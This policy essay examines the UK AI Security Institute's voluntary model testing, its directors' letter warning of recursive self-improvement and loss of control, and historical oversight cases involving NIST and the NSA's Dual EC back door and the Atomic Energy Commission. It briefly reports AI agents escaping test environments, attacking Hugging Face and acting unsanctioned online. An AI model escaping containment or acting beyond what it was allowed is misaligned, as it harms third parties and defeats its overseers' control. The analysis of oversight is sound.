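In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a debate on 24 February, the government said the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit" and the priorities it had always had, which were serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute's work did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Other parts of the department would handle such questions, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme.

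The founding paper had put both safety and security in scope. If the priorities had not changed, the new name was only a clarification, but critics thought that something had been lost. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, objected that the government had cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work and might leave many harms to ordinary people unaddressed. Oduro made a similar complaint about the American centre, which was narrowing its scope at about the same time.

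The government had a reasonable argument for the exclusion. Deciding what counts as a biased answer takes political judgement, and an institute that publishes such decisions will soon have to defend them to whichever party they offend. CAISI's test for Chinese government narratives ran into that problem. An institute that only tests whether a model can help make a nerve agent can more easily persuade both sides that it is doing science.

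The weaker part of the government's case was its promise that other bodies would do the work. The Tony Blair Institute, which is generally enthusiastic about AI, observed that many British regulators lack the resources, powers and expertise to deal with it, and that bias, privacy and misinformation therefore get too little attention. None of those regulators has AISI's early access to models. A developer could therefore learn before release that its model is too helpful to hackers without anyone in government having checked whether it treats job applicants unfairly.

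The focus on "security" doesn't seem to have pushed out the study of AI systems that escape human control, though some feared it would. Such systems were the original concern of many people in AI safety. In a letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI's research page still lists autonomous systems among its subjects. The strongest evidence is a November 2026 letter from AISI's directors to the prime minister, which was mainly about loss of control.

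### Testing by invitation

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Leading companies agreed to submit new models at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. But the following year, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs had found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that refused, according to the statement on Wired-Gov. This mild sanction would at least have let the public know which models AISI had not been able to test.

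Companies have reasons to cooperate. They get free testing from people with access to classified information, and they can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined the model. They are likely to value these benefits most when they expect a good result, or at least expect only problems they can fix quietly.

MPs looked at the arrangement again in 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several companies' test environments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but stresses that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor disclosure of incidents, and a company need not act when AISI considers a model more dangerous than the company does. As the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains,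 the committee's hearings also showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, which leaves each developer to decide how much danger is acceptable.

The committee wants ministers, answerable to Parliament, to decide that instead, with AISI supplying the evidence and a separate regulator enforcing the limits. Keeping AISI out of enforcement has a scientific advantage, because engineers will probably speak more openly to researchers than to officials who might halt their product. The government has not committed itself. Narayan (2026), replying to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote only that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

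Testing by invitation can also affect the tester's honesty. A company can reward a discreet evaluator with early access to its next model and make a troublesome one wait, without either side having to mention it. Outsiders would have trouble detecting the effect, because it would consist mostly of omissions. Nobody has shown that AISI softened a finding to keep a company friendly, and its report on Mythos was not reassuring. Companies can also limit what other evaluators publish. At a November hearing, Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript he posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

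### Seventeen days without new American models

The arrangement came under strain in September 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not shared its latest model, Mythos 5.1, with AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the story in the House of Commons. In the same session, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security".

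On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The request could explain Anthropic's decision, though the company may have had other reasons. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for governments to help pace the development of frontier AI. This left the company in an awkward position, since it wanted more public oversight but AISI, one of the most experienced public testers, did not have its model.

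The companies' access arrangements with AISI resumed after 17 days, in what the *Telegraph* called a White House U-turn. AISI then tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The episode probably did little practical damage, but it showed that American companies' cooperation with AISI depends on the US government, which British critics had mostly overlooked. MPs had worried since 2024 about companies that refuse to cooperate, but here the obstacle was a foreign government. It didn't need to accuse AISI of bad work or leaks, or even give the companies a formal order. American AI companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the White House, which can help or hurt them far more than AISI can.

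Washington's request had some justification. If a model may be able to break into American power stations, American officials will want to know before they let another country's officials examine it, even an ally's. But if AISI has to wait while American agencies use the 30 days that Trump's order allows them, it may get the model too close to launch to change anything.

A British law could require companies to provide access to their models, but they might then face contradictory demands from two governments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain can make demands of companies that sell there, but this gives it less leverage before a model goes on sale, which is when AISI most wants to see it.

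Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can't take privileged access for granted and should become less dependent on it. They suggest, for example, that it set requirements for private testing firms and do more research on ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. These are sensible suggestions, but they wouldn't replace early testing, which may catch flaws before they reach the public.

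### When the testers cause an incident

In July 2026 AISI's own tests led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Eastern Eye reports more generally that models in the institute's recent tests did harmful things without being instructed to. Testers need strong containment and a rule requiring them to disclose their own incidents. On 4 September the committee's chair asked ministers, in a letter published by UK Parliament, what reporting requirements applied after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the same question applies to a government laboratory.

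A tester like AISI has the same reasons as a company to keep an accident quiet, and a few more. Publicity may embarrass ministers and make developers reluctant to hand over their models, and officials can call the details sensitive. But if people discover that AISI hid a failure of its own, they will be less likely to trust it when it says a company's containment is inadequate. AISI should immediately tell anyone whose system was affected. It can wait to publish an account until the flaw has been fixed, but someone outside its ministry should decide how long it can wait, because the ministry would be embarrassed too.

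### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's most prominent statement so far is *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a four-page letter from its two directors dated Sunday, 29 November. On Monday Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon.

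The directors' argument starts from the fact that AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and there is evidence that this speeds up development. The business magazine Inc. Russia, which gave a detailed account of the letter, lists some of the figures. In August 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days of work each day, up from about half a working day at the start of the year.

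The process might end in recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. No company has reported reaching that point. But de Zoete and Burnikell also see a danger in partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to check the work with other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss may carry over into the next generation of models. De Zoete and Burnikell add that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so governments and independent researchers may learn late what the models can do.

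They warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the conclusion that Burnham read out, they wrote that if AI stays on its present course, its capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control it. They added that they believed this but "remain highly uncertain".

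The directors word the prediction carefully, presenting it as their opinion, stating how confident they are and making it conditional on nothing changing. They describe how far automation will go as "highly uncertain" and say that a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data and the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results could slow it down. They also admit that many of their statistics come from the developers' own internal estimates.

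The press gave that last admission too little weight. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the systems whose productivity they are measuring, and both have publicly predicted that AI will automate research. The OpenAI figure measures the amount of work the agents did, not its quality. AISI has firmer evidence about hacking. Its researchers estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 they had cut that estimate to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is good evidence of fast progress, but it doesn't show that models are close to building their own successors.

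A sceptic could also complain that the warning is hard to refute. "No reliable evidence" that safety techniques will work is a much weaker claim than evidence that they will fail. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the directors think signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun. A lack of signs would therefore be weak evidence against the warning. But a warning would be of little use if it came only after proof that the process had begun, because the process may then be hard to stop. The complaint is a reason to give AISI better data, so that its researchers could replace some of the companies' estimates with their own measurements.

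Accounts of the letter became more alarming as other people passed it on. In Byrne's transcript, Burnham reads the passage about recursive self-improvement and then comments that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed those words to AISI, while the Associated Press correctly attributed them to Burnham. He also described the world as approaching "a dangerous tipping point", which is much more definite than the passages he quoted. Because AISI had published the full text, readers could compare Burnham's account with what the scientists wrote, which they can't do when an official summarises a classified assessment.

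However, the letter is weaker evidence of scientific freedom than it looks, because Burnham chose to publish it and it supported a policy he was announcing at the same hearing. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Andrew McDonald of Politico, who thought Downing Street felt a need to "show that it has a grip on the issue" after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. A letter telling a prime minister that his own policy was making things worse would be a harder test, but nothing in AISI's legal position guarantees that the public would see it.

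### Voluntary standards and the Manchester Compact

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun work on standards before the letter. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) says that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model, and that several practices for managing them have fallen behind. AISI proposed to work with developers and experts from other governments, including those at CAISSI, on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. It added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

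De Zoete and Burnikell promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. By the end of November the Prime Minister's Office was describing a more ambitious plan. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it referred to "new international standards", which AISI would publish for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could both describe the same document, but companies would not have to follow a voluntary standard even if it were called international.

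The standards are meant to feed into the Manchester Compact, an agreement that Burnham hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

1. People keep control of AI systems, can tell when something is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
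3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies.
4. AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail raises an awkward question about AISI, which Burnham has offered to companies and other countries as an independent evaluator. If AISI also writes the standards, it will be judging companies against its own rules, much as critics say the NSA director does with the American threshold for hacking. The British version is less worrying because AISI plans to publish its standards, so another laboratory could apply them and reach a different verdict. Having another body do the routine checking would be safer still. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private testing firms and that the UK Accreditation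 Service, which already certifies other kinds of laboratories, decide which firms meet them.

They also want AISI to help British testing firms win business, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. But the American centre's duty to promote American AI made its reports on Chinese models easier to dismiss, and an AISI that promoted British firms would invite similar suspicion whenever its standards suited them. That suspicion could weaken the advantage AISI has in being, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it, the product of neither AI superpower.

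Burnham will need both superpowers for an effective compact, but Trump has dismissed the idea that AI needs guardrails other than a strong and smart president. The timetable is also tight. The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI's directors think automated research could speed up AI progress considerably that year, and Burnham told MPs that waiting for the summit before acting would leave it too late.

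## Cryptography: NIST and the NSA

NIST and the NSA have worked together on encryption standards since the 1970s, when NIST was still called the National Bureau of Standards. The Bureau needed the help, since officials at the National Science Foundation thought the NSA had the government's only competent cryptographers. But the NSA also intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, which is easier when other people's encryption is weak. In the 1970s, its advice on a cipher left one part stronger than outsiders realised and another weaker than many of them wanted. In the 2000s, it supplied a random-number generator that very probably had a back door, a hidden weakness that would let anyone who knew a secret number read protected traffic.

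### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked the public for an encryption algorithm (a procedure for scrambling data with a secret key) to protect the government's unclassified data. Few people replied. IBM, which had built encryption for a cash transaction system, responded to a second call in August 1974. The Bureau consulted the NSA, judged IBM's algorithm the best of those submitted, and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

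Critics of DES worried about the length of its key and about its eight tables, called S-boxes. The key had 56 binary digits, or bits, which allow about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number. The NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM had started from 64. Each S-box replaces six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only nonlinear part of DES, so badly chosen tables would have reduced the cipher to equations that are easy to solve. IBM published the tables but would not share all of its reasons for them, saying the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive information from the tests. Some people suspected that the NSA had planted a trapdoor.

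The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) rejected that charge. The committee's staff concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped develop the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The full study was classified, so the public could not check these findings.

Better evidence came around 1990, when the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published work on differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at the differences between the outputs. Some differences appear more often than others, which gives clues about the key. DES resisted the attack remarkably well. Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The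 IBM team already knew about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. One rule was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. As a result, an attacker would have to get the victim's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages. IBM kept the design rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because the rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

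Coppersmith was defending his own work, as he acknowledges. But his account requires less trust than the Senate's, because anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and outsiders had already worked out several of those rules.

The short key used by DES was a weakness anyone could see. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought a machine costing $10 million to $12 million could try every key in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists whom the Senate staff consulted thought DES was good for at least five to ten years, a short time for a national standard. By 1994 some users were encrypting everything three times with two keys to make such a search harder.

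The critics could properly assess only the key, and they had good reason to worry about it, but they were wrong about the S-boxes. Secrecy protected a valuable attack technique, and DES users were safe from that attack before they knew it existed. But the secrecy also led to well over a decade of suspicion of the government over the S-boxes, the best part of the design. The episode also gave the NSA a good argument to use when people later distrusted its unexplained advice.

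### Voluntary review and the Corson report

During the argument over DES, university researchers were inventing powerful new ciphers. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how the government reacted. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its symposium might break arms export law. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The Patent Office then ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order in June 1978 after an outcry.

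The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had neither sought nor received security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the NSA would return it promptly, explaining any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish regardless of the outcome.

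Davida, a member, wrote a dissent arguing that a voluntary system might be the first step towards a compulsory one, and that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems. The early results were milder than he feared. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome of both cases. The NSA was less happy with the system as a whole, because a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do serious damage. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, called the system a failure and argued for legislation. Both verdicts are possible because a voluntary system can work well for the papers it receives and still offer no protection against an author who doesn't take part.

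The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, considered whether other sciences should copy the arrangement. The panel thought it was unlikely to suit them. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. It also had a single government agency that understood the work. Today's AI research is far too large for that kind of informal arrangement.

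For university research in general, the panel wanted no restrictions at all unless a technology met four conditions:

1. It was developing rapidly, with little time between the basic science and its application.
2. It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage from it in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

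The panel said officials should consider classifying government-funded research that would clearly lead to military products soon. In the few cases that met all four conditions but did not justify classification, a funding agency could have 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count the restrictions it imposed, so that people could see whether officials were using an exceptional power routinely.

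### NSDD-189

President Reagan settled much of the matter in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Such research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to use classification if national security required control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data*, agencies had to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the grant, though they could review grants again later.

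This rule is useful to scientists because classification is a formal decision by someone legally authorized to make it, and a researcher can find out about it before accepting the money. Officials had also been using vague labels such as "sensitive", which give no such certainty.

The directive ends with an exception for restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. statutes", which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* criticised as a loophole. The Arms Export Control Act, which Meyer had cited in 1977, is one such statute. The Pentagon reaffirmed the directive in 2010, but the National Academies have since warned that a newer category, "controlled unclassified information", makes the boundary between open and secret research less clear.

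NSDD-189 limits what the government may do to other people's research. It does not cover what a security agency contributes to a public standard, or whether the agency has to explain its contribution. The next serious failure involved such a contribution.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and its two points

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. A computer gathers a little real randomness and uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to expand it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps an internal number called its state, and anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the stream.

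In June 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, a standard with four random number generators. Kelsey (2015), one of the two NIST cryptographers listed as its authors, said in a presentation, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, that the NSA had supplied two of the generators. One of the NSA's generators was Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together by fixed rules. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from P and sP to s. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If s is the current state and x(...) means the first coordinate of a point, then each step of the generator does this:

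- Output: x(sQ), without its first 16 bits.
- Next state: x(sP).

Because of the kind of curve that the standard uses, there must be some number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can predict the generator as follows:

1. Take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives x(sQ), and the equation of the curve then gives the point sQ itself.
2. Multiply that point by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result is sP.
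3. Take the first coordinate, x(sP). This is the generator's next state, and every later output follows from it.

The attacker can use a few more bytes of output to eliminate the wrong guesses from the first step, and doesn't have to find s, which would be infeasible. The attack works only if the attacker knows d, and the easiest way to know d is to have chosen the points.

### What NIST knew before it published

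*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how the generator got into the standard, partly from documents released under freedom of information law. In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key would be the secret that opens the back door. Johnson added that one could also have generated Q by a standard public method, but that the "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had not allowed him to discuss it in public. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

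In an internal draft on generators of this type, he had written, "Okay, so here's the limit of my competence", and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". NIST had the formal power to reject the generator, but it relied on the NSA, which had supplied the generator, to judge whether it was any good.

Two employees of the company Certicom had discovered the possible back door by January 2005 but apparently did not tell the standards committee. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told the committee later that year, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices already used them, but that it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. NIST added an appendix on how to do so, but the same document advised against it, and products that used other points could not get NIST certification.

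In the spring of 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands also showed that the generator's output was biased, meaning measurably less random than it should have been. NIST published the standard anyway. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the obvious fix, outputting far fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door.

The NSA's influence also extended to international standards. The International Organization for Standardization was well advanced on its own standard for generating random numbers when the American delegation objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that contained Dual EC. The organization accepted this approach and published its standard in 2005, a year before NIST's.

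### Showing a back door without showing intent

Shumow and Ferguson presented the public warning, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara in August 2007. It described the attack and a test of it. They did not know the secret number behind NIST's Q, so they chose their own number and made a new Q from it for the test. In every trial, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally putting in a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer knew the secret number.

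They could not have gone further with the evidence they had. A value of d exists for any such pair of points, even one picked at random, so an honestly chosen Q looks exactly like a rigged one. Calculating d from the points, even if it had been feasible, would not have shown whether the designer had done the same.

The designer could have chosen the points in a way that proved from the start that it did not know the secret. Kelsey notes that NIST's standards already contained a method for doing this, although nobody seems to have used it. A sensible rule would therefore have put the burden of proof on whoever supplied the constants, but NIST put it on those who doubted them. After Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* publicised the finding, NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers and was not withdrawing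 the algorithm. Any such evidence would almost certainly have been in the NSA's classified files.

NIST changed its position only after a leak. On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default random-number generator in its BSAFE software. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) described the generator as little used because experts had long distrusted it. But NIST's own records listed it in dozens of commercial products, and most software buyers never check which generator a product uses.

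Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, has publicly defended the agency. He said in 2014 that it had wanted the generator for its own use and had expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That explains why the NSA wanted it in the standard, but not why it would pay a company to make it the default, or why it stopped Johnson from discussing another way to choose Q. George also complained that none of the critics had shown the attack working in practice with their own parameters, but Bernstein and colleagues had helped to do so a month earlier. Their team put new points into several widely used software libraries and attacked the encryption that protects web traffic. That protocol sends some random numbers unencrypted before using others to make secret keys, so an eavesdropper can see the output needed for the attack. Using a small cluster of computers, the team broke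 one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and another in about an hour.

The secret number for NIST's own points has never become public, so the case against the NSA remains circumstantial. It is still strong, and the innocent explanations leave too much unexplained.

### The 2014 review and NIST's new procedures

Soon after the Snowden reports, NIST told people to stop using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it withdrew its support for the generator. It also asked its main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it made cryptographic standards. The committee convened a panel of outside experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and unanimously adopted the panel's report that July.

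The experts blamed limited expertise at NIST and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. Kelsey also cites an insular editing committee that played down outside criticism, a champion for the generator on that committee, and records so poor that NIST later struggled to reconstruct its own decisions.

The committee said NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess and reject it when warranted". It did not tell NIST to break with the agency, despite FCW's headline. When NIST released the report, it explained that Congress had directed it in 2002 to consult agencies such as the NSA and avoid conflicting standards, so a complete break would have needed a change in the law. SecurityWeek reported that the committee asked NIST's managers to review that requirement and request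 changes wherever it hindered their independence.

Kelsey described the new procedures in 2015. NIST had previously named the NSA's co-authors in a document's acknowledgements, where readers could not tell how much they had written. It would now list every co-author as an author and identify anything the NSA contributed. An algorithm from the NSA would need public review and analysis before NIST considered it for a standard. NIST would publish the public comments on each draft and answer all of them openly, and it planned to keep its working notes and old drafts. It was also hiring more cryptographers and building closer links with universities.

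These rules would have made Dual EC harder to standardize. Readers would have known who wrote it, and NIST would have had to answer its critics in public. But NIST kept the generator for six years after Shumow and Ferguson had explained the problem to an audience of cryptographers, so publicity alone was not enough. Kelsey thought the procedural changes were mostly insufficient. He put more hope in a different culture at NIST and in having enough experts on the staff to disagree with the NSA, neither of which an agency can produce by changing its rules.

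### The relationship since then

Kelsey reported that by 2015 NIST's dealings with the NSA were already very different from two years before. But the two agencies kept working together, and they now collaborate on AI as well. The October 2026 practices for AI developers named the NSA's centre as a co-author, as the post-2014 rule on authorship would require.

NIST's safeguards for cryptography apply only to documents that NIST publishes, so they don't cover the threshold that the NSA sets for AI models under Executive Order 14409. Shumow and Ferguson didn't need a clearance to examine the algorithm, because anyone could download the standard that contained it. A critic of the NSA's AI benchmark would not have that advantage.

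## The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was a civilian US agency that made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power, funded radiation research and decided whether reactors were safe. The same five commissioners were responsible for the weapons, the power stations and the research that might count against either. NIST and the NSA, by contrast, belonged to different departments, so NIST could in principle reject the NSA's advice.

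Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, describes how the AEC handled reactor safety in the 1960s. He was the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work and sponsored the book. His conclusions are often severe, and he says the NRC left them to him and gave him full access to the records.

### Civilian control and Restricted Data

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Congress then transferred the work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* listed public welfare, free competition and world peace among its aims, but put them below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The president appointed the AEC's five commissioners for five-year terms, and they decided by majority vote. Contractors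 did most of the work, employing about 135,000 people in 1952 compared with the AEC's 6,700. Companies and universities ran its factories and laboratories, including the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore.

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. A single body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the AEC for both houses of Congress, which usually accepted its recommendations. Like the AEC, the committee wanted nuclear power to grow.

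The 1946 Act also created a new kind of secret, called Restricted Data. Normally, information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. Under the Act, all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power were secret unless the AEC decided otherwise. People later called such information "born secret". Taken literally, the definition covers anything a physicist works out at home about how to build part of a bomb, even without government money or documents.

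The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives much the same definition today. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, officials must keep reviewing the category and release whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Unlike the university research that NSDD-189 covers, Restricted Data stays secret unless officials act to release it.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

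After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". The commissioners' memorandum, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, describes a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commissioners consulted their outside scientific advisers, a group chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war.

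The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, consulted diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and unanimously advised against the hydrogen bomb programme. Its technical advice was that only building and testing a design would show whether it worked, and that only the problem of delivery would limit a working bomb's power. It also objected on strategic and moral grounds. In a signed statement reproduced in Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949), six of the eight members present said that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

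The advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The same report recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, and they thought the existing type of bomb was enough to deter a Soviet Union armed with the Super.

President Truman overruled them in January 1950. He was entitled to do so, since physicists have no special authority on moral questions and the commissioners had written that they could not settle the matter. A much better design in 1951 also weakened the technical objection. But the advice stayed secret until the 1970s, so the public could not judge whether Truman had good reason to reject it. After the committee's report became public, Herbert York, Livermore's first director, defended the committee in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, arguing that the United States could have waited without much danger.

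In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his left-wing friends and associations, many of which officials had known about for years, but the list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the following spring, the AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, cross-examined him about the committee's report. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which Robb quoted the report's statement that "a super bomb should never be produced", and Oppenheimer agreed that this opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort.

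In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance, a day before it would have expired. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, cast the dissenting vote. The majority said they based the decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not his views on the bomb. They had some grounds, because he admitted lying to wartime security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. Even so, other advisers could see that a scientist had given unwelcome advice in secret and later had to defend it at a hearing on whether he was a security risk.

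In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance, on the grounds that the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it. His case exposes a weakness in relying on cleared outside reviewers, because an agency that controls a reviewer's clearance can end the review without formally dismissing anyone.

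### The reactor accident study that the AEC didn't publish

Companies would not build nuclear power stations in the 1950s unless the government helped to insure them. Before agreeing, the Joint Committee asked how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in a 1957 report, WASH-740, that the worst accident they considered would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. They thought such an accident extremely unlikely but could only guess at the odds, which they put between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers offered.

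In 1964 the law was due to expire soon, and the Joint Committee asked for an update. Some AEC officials expected less severe results, since engineers had learned a lot about reactors in seven years. But reactors had also become much larger and contained more radioactive material. The Brookhaven team assumed that the core of a large reactor melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole in it. One of their estimates was 45,000 deaths. They also estimated $17 billion in damage and said that an accident could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

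Brookhaven declined to estimate how likely a major accident was, so the AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation. The firm was 95% confident that the odds were no worse than one in 500 per reactor each year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* points out that at that limit, 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year. The firm believed the true risk was lower, but there was too little operating experience to prove it.

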